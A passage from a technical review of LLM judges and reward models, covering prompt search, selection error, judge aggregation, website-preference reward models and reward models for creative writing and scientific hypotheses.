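| Stories | 0.464 | 0.545 | 0.406 | 0.519 |

The average gain is 29.4% in relative terms, or about 0.11 in correlation. Some of it reflects a weak starting prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, the MT-Bench prompt averages 0.428 across the five datasets and HPSS averages 0.537. Another hand-written prompt, which includes examples and asks for an analysis before the score, averages 0.470. When the researchers ran that prompt 20 times per item and combined the scores, it averaged 0.499 and did slightly better than HPSS on stories, but HPSS is still ahead overall and needs only one run per item.

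These are correlations, so they don't show whether the judge's scores became any closer to the human ones.

With only about 100 labelled items per dataset, the search found prompts that were only marginally worse than those found with more labels, and they still beat the hand-written ones. Searching for a prompt to judge one quality, using half of a dataset, cost about $8 with GPT-4o-mini.

A prompt that HPSS found on one dataset usually helped the same judge on another. Wen and colleagues tested eight such transfers, for example using a prompt for judging the coherence of summaries to judge the coherence of stories. All eight transferred prompts beat the MT-Bench prompt, and on average they kept about two thirds of the gain from a search on the new dataset. Moving a prompt to a different judge is riskier, because the most useful options differed between the two models. On average, GPT-4o-mini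 did best with ten examples and Qwen with three. Both judges usually did better without a reference answer they had written themselves.

### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

Wen and colleagues kept half of their labels out of the search because the score that wins a search is nearly always too high, a problem called selection error. Some prompts score well on the sample partly by chance, and a search that picks the highest score tends to pick one of them.

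Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests each on a separate random sample of 100 items. The scores will vary with a standard deviation of

$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} = 0.046$,

or 4.6 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the winning prompt will appear to be about 78.6% accurate. It looks 8.6 points better than it is, and it is no better than the other 19.

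Testing all the prompts on the same 100 items reduces the error, just as it makes a comparison of two prompts more precise. Only the items that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong can separate them. If any two prompts differ in this way on a share $d$ of the $n$ items, then

$\text{expected exaggeration} \approx m\sqrt{d/(2n)}$,

where $m$ depends on the number of prompts (1.16 for 5, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100). The last two columns of the table assume that $d$ is 10%.

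| Prompts tried | Separate samples of 100 items | The same 100 items | The same 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 points | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |

Prompts differ in quality, so a search often does find a better one, but the winning prompt's score in the search doesn't show how much better it is. Measuring that takes a held-out set of labelled items that played no part in the search, because the luck that raised the winner's score on the first sample doesn't carry over to the second. A held-out score from 100 items still has a margin of error of 9 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. It stays trustworthy only as long as the developer doesn't use it to choose a prompt. A developer who sees a disappointing held-out score, revises the prompt and tests it again on the same items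 has made them part of the search.

People who tune a prompt by hand run the same risk. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised the prompt for a DeepSeek V4 Pro judge until its verdicts came closer to 540 human labels. On 108 held-out items, DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Another model, Kimi, scored 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt, so the revisions may have partly adapted the prompt to DeepSeek's errors on the 540 items. The held-out set is small, and some of the fall may be chance, but without it the researchers would have had much less reason to doubt DeepSeek's verdicts.

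A held-out set can also be too small to be very useful. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge that received labelled examples from 20 questions and was tested on ten others. Its alignment score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. On completeness, one of the qualities it scored, its disagreements with the human labels fell from seven to five.

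Some researchers report results on the same items they used to choose a prompt. *SPEAR* (2026), a prompt-search system, does this for a set of general reasoning problems, following an earlier system. Selection error also affects the 9.9-point gain in PersonaJudge, because He and colleagues chose the best of 64 combinations by their scores on the test items. With 1,260 test verdicts, luck might account for 2 or 3 of those points, so most of the gain is probably real.

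### Prompt search for image judges

Many search programs show a language model a batch of the judge's mistakes and ask it to rewrite the judge's prompt. This is difficult when the judge scores images, because models reason less well about many images at once. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the images with written descriptions. An ordinary description may leave out the detail that matters, such as a hand with six fingers, so the program searches for a better description prompt as well as a better judge prompt.

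The inner search tries several prompts for describing images. It rates each by how much the judge's errors fall after a model uses the descriptions to rewrite the judge's prompt. The outer search then rewrites the judge's prompt using the best descriptions, and the cycle repeats up to five times. The judge always receives the real images.

The researchers tested the method with three open models as judges. They split the labels for each task equally between the search and a held-out test. The table gives held-out accuracy before and after the search.

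| Task | Labels for search / test | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe image | 110 / 110 | 67% → 82% | 65% → 84% | 69% → 90% |
| Does the image match the text? (yes/no) | 200 / 200 | 75% → 82% | 75% → 77% | 76% → 80% |
| How well does it match? (1–7) | 140 / 140 | 25% → 34% | 29% → 36% | 22% → 35% |
| How natural does it look? (1–7) | 100 / 100 | 8% → 14% | 21% → 28% | 30% → 38% |

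Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The safety gains are large enough to be convincing even with 110 test images, but a 2-point gain on 200 images could be chance.

However, the starting prompts were very short. The safety prompt was "Is this ad image safe or unsafe?", and the search turned prompts like this into detailed guidelines. A person might have achieved much of the same gain by spending an hour writing guidelines, but Pan and colleagues did not test that.

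Accuracy on naturalness stayed low partly because the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 7, while the human scores for the test images run from 1 to 5. Any answer of 6 or 7 is therefore wrong. The test set has 20 images for each score, so always answering "3" would be right 20% of the time. Qwen did worse than that even after the prompt search.

There is weaker evidence that the two-level search is better than simpler ones. On safety, its lead over the next best method was 14 points for Llama 4 Maverick but only 1 point for each of the other two judges.

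### Keeping a prompt up to date

A held-out set guards against choosing a prompt that scored well by luck. But it usually comes from the same source as the labels used for the search, so it can't show how the prompt will perform when the material changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this by repeating the search while a judge was in use.

The judge scored 500 turns of conversation with online shopping assistants from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. After each turn, the program received the average of three human scores. It searched for a better prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only turns that the judge had already scored, so each prompt was tested only on turns that had not been used to choose it. The researchers measured the average distance between the judge's scores and the human ones, so these results are not agreement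 rates.

They tried five search methods, alone and in combination. One was GEPA, which Omar and colleagues also used. Another, SIMBA, adds rules or examples from earlier turns. A third rewrites only the scoring rubric, and the last two search for the best set of examples in different ways.

In some runs, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. The table shows how much the search reduced the judge's error compared with the original prompt, for four setups on one type of stream. A negative figure means the search made the judge worse.

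| Judge and search method | Before the change | Just after | After the next search | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric rewriting | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA and example selection | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, example selection | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

Rubric rewriting cut the error by more than half at first, but when the mix of scores changed, it left the judge less accurate than it had been with the original prompt. The new rubric had probably taught the judge, in part, which scores were common, as worked examples may also do, and this misled the judge after the change. Kleinkop and colleagues say the results are consistent with this kind of specialisation but do not prove it. Example selection with Gemma improved accuracy less at first but lost almost no accuracy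 when the mix changed.

The researchers also tried starting a search whenever the recent error passed a threshold, instead of on a fixed schedule. Searching sooner in this way reduced the average error from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 with rubric rewriting. These figures are for the best of four settings, so they slightly overstate the improvement.

The biggest limitation is that a human score arrived immediately after every turn. A company that could get people to score every conversation would have little need for a judge. If only one turn in 20 had a label, the program would take much longer to detect a change and have far less to learn from. The experiment also covers only one dataset, with three runs for each type of stream.

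### A small model on top of several judges

Labels can also be used after the judges have given their scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, ran ten judges on each answer. Each judge had its own rubric, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. A small model then learned to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. Training this model takes little compute and leaves the judges unchanged.

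They compared two kinds of small model. A generalised additive model gives each judge its own curve and adds up the results:

$\text{predicted rating} = s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_{10}(x_{10})$,

where $x_1$ is the first judge's score and $s_1$ is its curve. The curve can be steep for a judge whose scores matter a lot and nearly flat for one whose scores don't. The other model is a small neural network, which can also learn that one score matters more when another is low. The researchers trained both on 1,600 answers and tested them on 400.

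They measured R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a method explains. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a method that always predicts the average rating.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Average of the ten judges, rescaled to fit the labels | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The neural network beat simple averaging by 0.080, or about 16%. More than half of that gain came from rescaling the average with a straight line, which corrects judges that are too generous or use too little of the scale. Learning a weight for each judge added only about 0.03. Averaging made a much bigger difference than any of these refinements. In ALTRA-TEST too, a simple majority vote of three prompts beat each prompt alone.

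Llama 3.1 405B, not people, wrote the labels in this experiment while playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The results therefore show that a small model can learn to predict one language model's ratings from those of other judges, but nobody has checked whether this works as well with human labels.

The simulated labels do illustrate how label noise limits a judge. Each rating in the main test came from one character picked at random. When Sprejer and colleagues kept the same judges but used the less noisy average of all 14 characters' ratings, the additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695.

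Sprejer and colleagues also simulated how a changed rubric might make judges harsher, more generous or more reluctant to give extreme scores. The R² of the simple average fell by up to 40%, while that of the small models remained fairly stable. They attribute this stability to the corrections that the small models learn for each judge in training.

That can only work if the training data already contains the altered scores. If every judge became half a point more generous after training, the additive model would apply its old curves to the higher scores and usually predict ratings that were too high. A developer who changes a rubric will therefore probably need to have the judges score the labelled answers again and then refit the small model.

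The simulated changes were also milder than the effect of rewording on real judges. They only stretched or shifted each judge's scores and kept its ranking of the answers the same, so a curve can easily undo them. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded their instructions, judges changed their ratings of some summaries but not others. No curve can correct that, because two summaries with the same score under the old wording may have different scores under the new one.

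## Website preferences: a trained reward model against prompted judges

The website experiment by Chi and colleagues is a useful test of the claim that a reward model with enough in-domain data can beat a prompted judge and cost less to run, because it compares both on the same pairs.

### The votes, the judges and the reward model

The labels come from Code Arena, a service where a user asks for a website, tries two versions built by unnamed models, and votes for one. Chi and colleagues took 6,858 pairs from July 2026, covering games, simulations, brand sites, data dashboards and other categories. They left out ties, websites that failed to build, pairs with nearly identical code, and votes from users who spent less than one minute or more than ten on the websites. The median user spent about three minutes before voting.

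A user judges a website by clicking around in it, while an LLM judge normally reads the code, so the researchers varied the evidence they gave the judges. Some judges saw only code, some also saw a screenshot of the landing page, and some also saw a recording of an AI agent using the website for up to 30 steps. In the best recordings, GPT 5.6 Luna chose each step after seeing the result of the last one. The researchers also tried two cheaper methods, one in which the agent planned every step in advance and one in which a program clicked on controls at random.

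The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna as the prompted judges, partly because they are cheap. For the reward model, they gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, a scalar output and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 20,160 pairs. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. All the training votes are older than the test votes, so the reward model had to judge websites built by newer models than those it had learned from, a problem developers also face in practice.

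### Agreement with code, screenshots and recordings

The table shows how often each judge picked the website that the user preferred. An asterisk marks a figure whose condition is inferred.

| Evidence | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Reward model, all code | Reward model, main code file only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% | 69.7% | 68.2%* |
| Code and screenshot | 67.6% | in between | in between |
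| Code and recording | 69.1% | 70.8%* | 70.2%* |

The inference is needed because Chi and colleagues report different results for the reward model in different passages. They give 69.7% for the full code alone and 69.0% for recordings without code. Elsewhere they report that recordings raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.2%. Since 68.2% is lower than 69.7%, it almost certainly comes from the version of the experiment in which the model saw only the main file, App.tsx. Their best result, 70.8%, would then be for all the code plus a recording. They also report 70.1% for recordings without code, but this comes from a side experiment that used a single selected model instead of the average of five.

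Recordings added 2.0 points when the reward model was given only the main file, and 1.1 when it was given all the code. The model's input limit of 32,768 tokens per website may explain the difference. Only 10% of websites reached that limit with code alone, but 60% did with code and a recording, so adding a recording often meant losing some of the code.

GPT 5.6 Luna did not judge significantly better when given screenshots or recordings. The researchers speculate that it is so well adapted to reading code that it makes poor use of pictures.

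### Better evidence against training

With code and recordings, the trained reward model beat Gemini by 1.7 points. Gemini gained 3.5 points when it received recordings as well as code, about twice the further gain from training.

Training helped more when the judge saw only code than when it had recordings. On code alone, the reward model led Gemini by 4.1 points if Gemini read all the code, or 2.6 if it read only the main file. The gains from training and recordings overlap, since the 4.1 points from training and 3.5 from recordings would add up to 7.6, but the reward model with recordings was only 5.2 points ahead of Gemini with code alone. Perhaps the votes taught the reward model to guess from the code how a website would look and behave, which a recording shows directly.

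The reward model's 1.7-point lead over Gemini is probably real, although the researchers did not test it for significance. Their tests compare kinds of evidence. By a rough estimate, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points even if exactly one of the two judges was right on 40% of the pairs. The lead is still small for 20,160 labels.

The claim about cost is harder to assess because the paper does not compare costs. A 9-billion-parameter model that reads only code should be cheap to run, and at 69.7% it did about as well as Gemini with recordings. But the 70.8% version also needs recordings. An agent that looks at the screen before every step may need 30 model calls per website, or 60 per pair, and training a reward model does not reduce that number.

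The quality of the recordings also matters. In a separate experiment on games, Chi and colleagues trained reward models on recordings made by GPT 5.4 Mini, then tested them on recordings made by Qwen3.5-27B. The 9B model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.4%, below the 68.6% it reached when trained on code alone. The researchers attribute the drop to the weaker agent, but part of it may come from the mismatch between training and test recordings. A model trained on pre-planned recordings did slightly worse when tested on the better step-by-step recordings (68.7%) than on pre-planned ones (69.0%).

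Two reward models with similar agreement can also have learned different things. Chi and colleagues used a code-only reward model and a recording-only one separately to train a model that builds websites. With the recording-only reward model, the website builder wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% with the code-only one. Code-based reward models are known to favour long code, which a test of agreement on finished pairs would not reveal.

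### Larger reward models on games

To see whether a bigger reward model does better, the researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 8,640 pairs of games and tested them on 3,327 other pairs. They trained the 4B model five times for each kind of evidence, and the two larger models ten times. The table gives average agreement and the standard deviation across training runs.

| Reward model | Code | Code and screenshot | Code and recording |
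|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.8% ± 0.6 | 68.8% ± 1.0 | 70.2% ± 0.6 |
| 9B | 68.6% ± 0.6 | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 70.2% ± 0.5 |
| 27B | 69.8% ± 0.7 | 70.7% ± 0.6 | 71.4% ± 0.5 |

Increasing the model size from 4B to 9B made almost no difference, and increasing it from 9B to 27B added 1.2 to 1.4 points. Giving the model recordings as well as code added 1.4 to 1.6 points at every size. A 4B model with recordings therefore did about as well as a 27B model with code alone.

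Repeated runs are useful here because many of these differences are about as large as the random variation between runs. For the 9B model, adding a screenshot raised the average by 0.7 points. If the researchers had trained each version only once, the version with the screenshot would have scored lower more than one time in five, assuming independent, normally distributed runs.

The gain comes from the pictures in the recordings. When the 9B model was given the code and a written log of the agent's actions and reasoning, but no pictures, it scored 68.7%, the same as with code alone. With pictures and no log, it scored 70.2%.

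Four frames of a recording gave much of the benefit of all 26. A 9B model given no code scored 64.4% with only the first frame, 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26. Sharper screenshots hardly helped, so the improvement seems to have come from showing how the game changed over time.

### What changing the format did on WebDevJudge

Chi and colleagues did not vary the judge's instructions. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) varied them in *WebDevJudge*, using 654 pairs of websites from an earlier collection of votes on the same platform. They discarded the users' votes, and two of them, both experts, relabelled the pairs using a detailed checklist for each request. The experts called 17% of the pairs ties.

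Showing the judge both websites at once had the largest effect. Across 17 models, it raised agreement by an average of more than 8 points over scoring each website separately. GPT-4.1, the best judge, rose from 60.9% to 70.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that separate scoring requires a fixed internal standard of quality, which prompted models lack. A scalar reward model also scores each website separately, but training on pairs gives it a common scale.

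When the judge compared two websites, its instructions made little difference. The table shows agreement when the judge only named the better website and when it rated both on 13 criteria.

| Judge | Names the better website | Rates both on 13 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 66.7% | 67.1% |

With 654 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about 3.5 points, so none of these differences is convincing. The format mattered more when judges scored websites separately. Replacing the 5-point ratings with the experts' yes/no checklist raised GPT-4.1 from 60.9% to 65.0% and DeepSeek V3 from 59.9% to 66.3%.

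The judge's score again depended on the kind of evidence it received. GPT-4.1 reached 60.6% with only screenshots, 69.6% with only code and 70.3% with both. Adding screenshots to code therefore raised its score by 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash in the experiment by Chi and colleagues.

The two papers' results for AI agents that try out the websites seem to conflict, but the setups differed. On WebDevJudge, a system that relied on such an agent reached only 60.6%, well below the best judges. It scored each website separately, a format in which GPT-4.1 also fell well short of its best result, with 60.9% using ratings and 65.0% using the checklist. Chi and colleagues used a much more favourable setup, giving their recordings to a judge that also had the code and saw both websites.

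A second test by Li and colleagues suggests why reading a page's code and using the page complement each other. GPT-4.1, reading only code, and an agent using the pages each judged whether 502 web page features, such as a clickable tab or an editable text field, worked. Both were right 75.1% of the time, but they made different mistakes. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4.1 rejected 10% of the working features and accepted about 43% of the broken ones, perhaps because code can look right and still fail in use. The agent accepted about 19% of the broken features but rejected 30% of the working ones, often because it had failed to operate the page.

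### How much of the gap is left

On WebDevJudge, people matched the experts' labels on 84.6% of pairs, 14 points more than GPT-4.1. That gap does not apply to the experiment by Chi and colleagues, which used single votes from ordinary users and excluded ties. These votes are noisier than the experts' labels, so no judge could match them as often.

A small check by Li and colleagues gives a better idea of the limit. Before they introduced the checklists, two experts judged 100 pairs from the original collection. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with each other 91.3% of the time but with the users' votes only 77.4% of the time. Suppose that experts and users share the same majority view, that an expert's verdict matches it with probability $e$ and a user's with probability $u$, and that all pairs are equally hard. Then

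$e^2 + (1-e)^2 = 0.913$ and $eu + (1-e)(1-u) = 0.774$.

The first equation gives $e \approx 0.95$, and the second then gives $u \approx 0.80$. A judge that always returned the majority view would match about 80% of the users' votes.

This limit is probably too high for the pairs that Chi and colleagues used. They removed pairs that the user called a tie, but not pairs that an expert would call one. If experts would call 17% of the pairs a tie, as on WebDevJudge, and users vote on those roughly at random, the limit falls to about 75% (0.83 × 80% + 0.17 × 50%).

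If the limit on accuracy is 75% to 80%, Gemini 3 Flash with code alone falls 9 to 14 points short of it, and the reward model with code and recordings falls 4 to 9 points short. Training and the added recordings together would then have closed between a third and just over half of the gap.

These estimates are rough. The 77.4% comes from at most 100 pairs, so its margin of error is at least 8 points, and the reward model could already be at the limit. The gap could also be larger than 9 points, because experts may care about different things from users, such as correct behaviour more than looks. Some of their disagreement with users would then come from taste rather than noise, and a model trained on users' votes could learn the users' taste. Having several users vote on a few hundred of the July pairs would give a much better estimate.

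### What the comparison leaves open

The reward model beat two inexpensive judges, which does not show that it would beat a stronger one. Chi and colleagues did not use GPT 5.6 Sol to predict users' preferences, although they used it elsewhere in the paper. There, they asked three versions of GPT 5.6 to try out games and identify broken features. Sol, the most capable, identified 71.1% of them, and Luna, the cheapest, identified 65.2%.

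The prompted judges also had far less information about the voters. The reward model learned from 20,160 votes, while the paper describes no test in which Gemini or Luna saw example votes, and no search for a better prompt. The appendix includes the instructions for the agents that made the recordings but not those for the judges, so other researchers cannot check whether the judges' prompt was good. The WebDevJudge results suggest that rewording the prompt would change little, but none of the formats tested there told the judge how users tend to vote. A few labelled examples might provide that information.

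Chi and colleagues also did not vary the number of training pairs in a controlled way, so their results cannot show how much data is enough. Their two sets of experiments used different amounts, but too much else changed between them. Without code, the 9B model trained on 8,640 game pairs reached 69.3% on games, while a selected model from the main experiment, trained on 20,160 pairs of all kinds, reached 75.0%. The test pairs were different, and a newer agent had made the recordings.

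The training data are private, so outsiders cannot settle this by retraining the reward model on fewer pairs. The researchers have released 6,390 of the test pairs, enough to test stronger judges or few-shot prompts.

Seven of the nine authors are affiliated with Arena, the company that runs Code Arena and collects the votes. Arena has a commercial interest in showing that votes are useful for training reward models. In July 2026, it introduced AutoEval, a service that uses such models to score new language models before enough people have voted on them. Arena says its reward model for text, trained on millions of votes, predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash and Pro. That would be a much bigger lead than the 1.7 points on websites, but it is weak evidence that more votes would widen the lead on websites. Arena does not describe the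 test behind the figure in its announcement, and the text and website models differ in task as well as in amount of training data.

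## Creative writing and scientific hypotheses: reward models trained for one kind of judgement

The reward model that Chi and colleagues trained on 20,160 votes beat Gemini 3 Flash by less than 2 points when both had recordings of the websites. Researchers report bigger leads for trained models on stories and scientific ideas. Judging these takes taste or expertise, and a general-purpose judge may not apply the same standard as the raters. But some of the reported lead comes from how the experimenters chose the test pairs and questioned the judges.

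### Stories that Reddit readers voted for

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers, one user posts an idea for a story, other users write it, and readers upvote the versions they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these votes into preference pairs. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt and have at least 10 upvotes, and the loser has at least 25% fewer upvotes than the winner. The winner must also have been posted later, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. Longer stories won 65% of the resulting pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

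| Model | How it judged | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Prompted | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompted | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 58.1% |
| Llama 8B | Trained, scalar | 78% |
| Qwen 7B | Trained, generative | 78% |

Training was worth about 20 points to the small Llama model, but only 5 points separate the trained models from the best prompted judge. The margin of error is under 2 points, so the 5-point lead is real. (Training a generative model to write out its reasoning first lowered agreement to 72%.)

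Fein and colleagues wrote six prompt templates for the prompted judges and, for each family of models, kept the one that did best on 500 training pairs. Three of the six told the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, so some judges may have been told whose taste to match. None of the templates included example stories with their vote counts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 5-point gap a few examples could have closed.

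Nobody knows how close 78% is to the highest accuracy a judge could reach, because the noise in upvotes is hard to measure. The closest pairs in LitBench have 14 votes against 10. If two equally good stories would each attract 12 upvotes on average, and readers vote independently, their counts would differ by 4 or more almost half the time, and no judge could predict from the text which story got more.

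The researchers also trained a small Llama model on two larger sets, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, that skipped some of the filters, and both results were worse than with the 43,827 filtered pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without the length correction. Without the length correction, the model also strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

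Fein and colleagues also tested the scalar model on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, it ranked 64 stories, and 10 to 13 crowd workers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. These results only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the reward model generalises, since a good judge's first and last choices out of 64 should be easy to tell apart. The 64 stories may have been quite similar, or crowd workers and Reddit users may want different things from a story.

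### Expert edits and machine prose

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used professional writers' edits instead of votes. Their training data, LAMP, consists of paragraphs that language models wrote and professionals improved, with quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. They used 1,000 of these paragraphs to train the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), which is built on a small model that reads text but does not generate it. The best version learned two tasks at once, picking the edited paragraph out of a pair and predicting the score of a single paragraph.

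They tested it on 4,729 pairs from five datasets. The table gives agreement with the labels in percent.

| Dataset | What each pair contains | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five examples | o3 | WQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | 7.5 | 39.5 | 67.7 | 99.8 |
| LAMP | AI drafts and expert edits | 37.8 | 40.3 | 41.4 | 72.6 |
| Art or Artifice | Stories by people and AI | 56.2 | 68.8 | 85.4 | 80.6 |
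| Style Mimic | An acclaimed author and a student imitating them | 47.7 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers, with labels from the public | 55.4 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Average | | 40.9 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 74.3 |

Five examples raised GPT-4o's average by 13 points, a far bigger gain than in most of the few-shot experiments covered so far, but further examples didn't raise it any more. Even with examples, GPT-4o did worse than chance on Synthetic Mirror and LAMP, and Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that examples are not enough.

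WQRM's 10-point lead over OpenAI's o3 depends heavily on two of the five datasets, LAMP and Synthetic Mirror. LAMP is the source of WQRM's training data, and in Synthetic Mirror the human text is always the preferred answer. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI writing, scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror without judging quality, and its average over the five datasets was 65.0%, slightly above o3's. On the other three datasets, o3 averages 71% and WQRM 66%.

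WQRM does more than detect AI text. In a separate test, nine professional writers ranked versions of drafts that were all machine-written, and their preferences matched WQRM's 66% of the time. When its scores for two versions differed by more than 3 points, an individual writer agreed with it about 80% of the time. But these were AI drafts with edits like those in LAMP, so WQRM was making the kind of judgement it had been trained to make. It did no better than chance at predicting the public's votes in LM Arena.

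### Pairs without the easy clues

General reward models, which are trained to judge all kinds of chat answers, do badly on some writing tests. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, on which scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Differences between the pairs in the two benchmarks explain why this is so far below the 78% on LitBench. The details of WritingPreferenceBench below come from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of its pairs.

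| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Reddit users | More than 20 language models |
| Raters | Readers who upvoted stories | 11 professionals who scored creativity, style and emotional resonance |
| Length | Balanced over the whole dataset | Matched within each pair |
| Mistakes | Some stories contain them | Both texts are grammatical and factually accurate |
| Genres | Short stories | Eight kinds of writing, including poetry, humour and promotional text |

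A reward model that has learned to favour correct, error-free or longer answers has no basis for choosing between two texts that are correct, error-free and equally long. The bigger difference is that the LitBench models were trained on 43,827 pairs from the same forum as the test, while the general reward models were not.

*Beyond Correctness* blames the scalar design instead, because generative reward models that reason before their verdict scored 81.8% on the same benchmark. The paper suggests that judging subjective quality requires intermediate reasoning. That can't hold for writing in general, since a scalar model tied for first on LitBench, where reasoning made the generative model worse. Training both kinds of model on the same professional scores would be a fairer test of the design.

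Average accuracy on this benchmark obscures large differences between genres, with individual models scoring anywhere from 18.2% to 92% depending on the genre. At 18.2%, a model preferred the text the professionals liked less about 82% of the time.

### Scientists' ratings of machine-written hypotheses

The largest collection of expert labels comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the background of recent preprints, then emailed the preprints' authors and asked each to rate five hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings covering novelty, feasibility, the probability that the hypothesis is true, and willingness to adopt it.

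The researchers turned the ratings into pairs by comparing hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, and trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to give each hypothesis a separate score for novelty, feasibility and probability. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with one addition:

$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - \lambda m)$,

where $m$ is the difference between the scientist's two ratings and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters. A lead of 1 in the model's scores normally gives a loss of 0.31. If the scientist's ratings differ by 2 points and $\lambda$ is 1, the same lead gives a loss of 1.31, so training pushes the scores further apart.

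Five hypotheses can form ten pairs, but the researchers used only the four pairs of hypotheses ranked next to each other. If a scientist prefers the first hypothesis to the second and the second to the third, a preference for the first over the third is already implied. When the researchers included these implied pairs, accuracy rose to about 90% on the training data and fell below 60% on new data.

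The table shows percentage agreement with the scientists. Results for the judges and the general reward model come from 5,000 held-out pairs, and results for the trained models come from held-out ratings in one field.

| Evaluator | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, rates each hypothesis | 41 | 55 | 43 | 46 |
| DeepSeek R1, rates each hypothesis | 40 | 48 | 41 | 43 |
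| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates each hypothesis | 36 | 43 | 30 | 36 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, compares the two | 59 | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek R1, compares the two | 56 | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the two | 58 | 60 | 53 | 57 |
| Best general reward model (Skywork, 8B) | 53 | 55 | 49 | 52 |
| Trained on biology ratings | 62 | 67 | 69 | 66 |
| Trained on social science ratings | 62 | 67 | 64 | 64 |

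Bao and colleagues emphasise an average gain of 14 points over the strongest baselines, which matches their biology model's lead over the Skywork model. A prompted judge that compares the two hypotheses directly is a stronger baseline than Skywork, and the biology model leads the best such judge by 6 points.

Even that lead depends on having enough data from the field. A single model trained on all four fields averaged 61% in biology, about the same as o4-mini Deep Research got by comparing hypotheses directly. In chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the preprints, a model trained on chemistry ratings alone got 48% on feasibility, while the model trained on all four fields got 59%.

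As a human reference, the researchers measured how often two peer reviewers agree on which of two conference papers is better, and found that they agree 61.0% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, the highest possible agreement with one reviewer would be about 73%. But peer reviewers judging whole papers may be more or less consistent than scientists judging ideas derived from their own work. Asking some of the scientists to rate the same hypotheses again a month later would have given a better estimate.

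### What a tie does to a judge's score

The judges did so badly on separate ratings largely because they gave nearly everything a middling score. Encouraging them to use the extremes raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 on a scale of 1 to 9. A judge gets no credit when it gives both hypotheses the same rating, because the test set contains no human ties.

If a judge ties on a share $t$ of the pairs and is right on a share $a$ of the others, its accuracy is

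$(1-t) \times a$.

If it has to choose and flips a coin whenever it would have tied, its accuracy becomes

$(1-t) \times a + t/2$.

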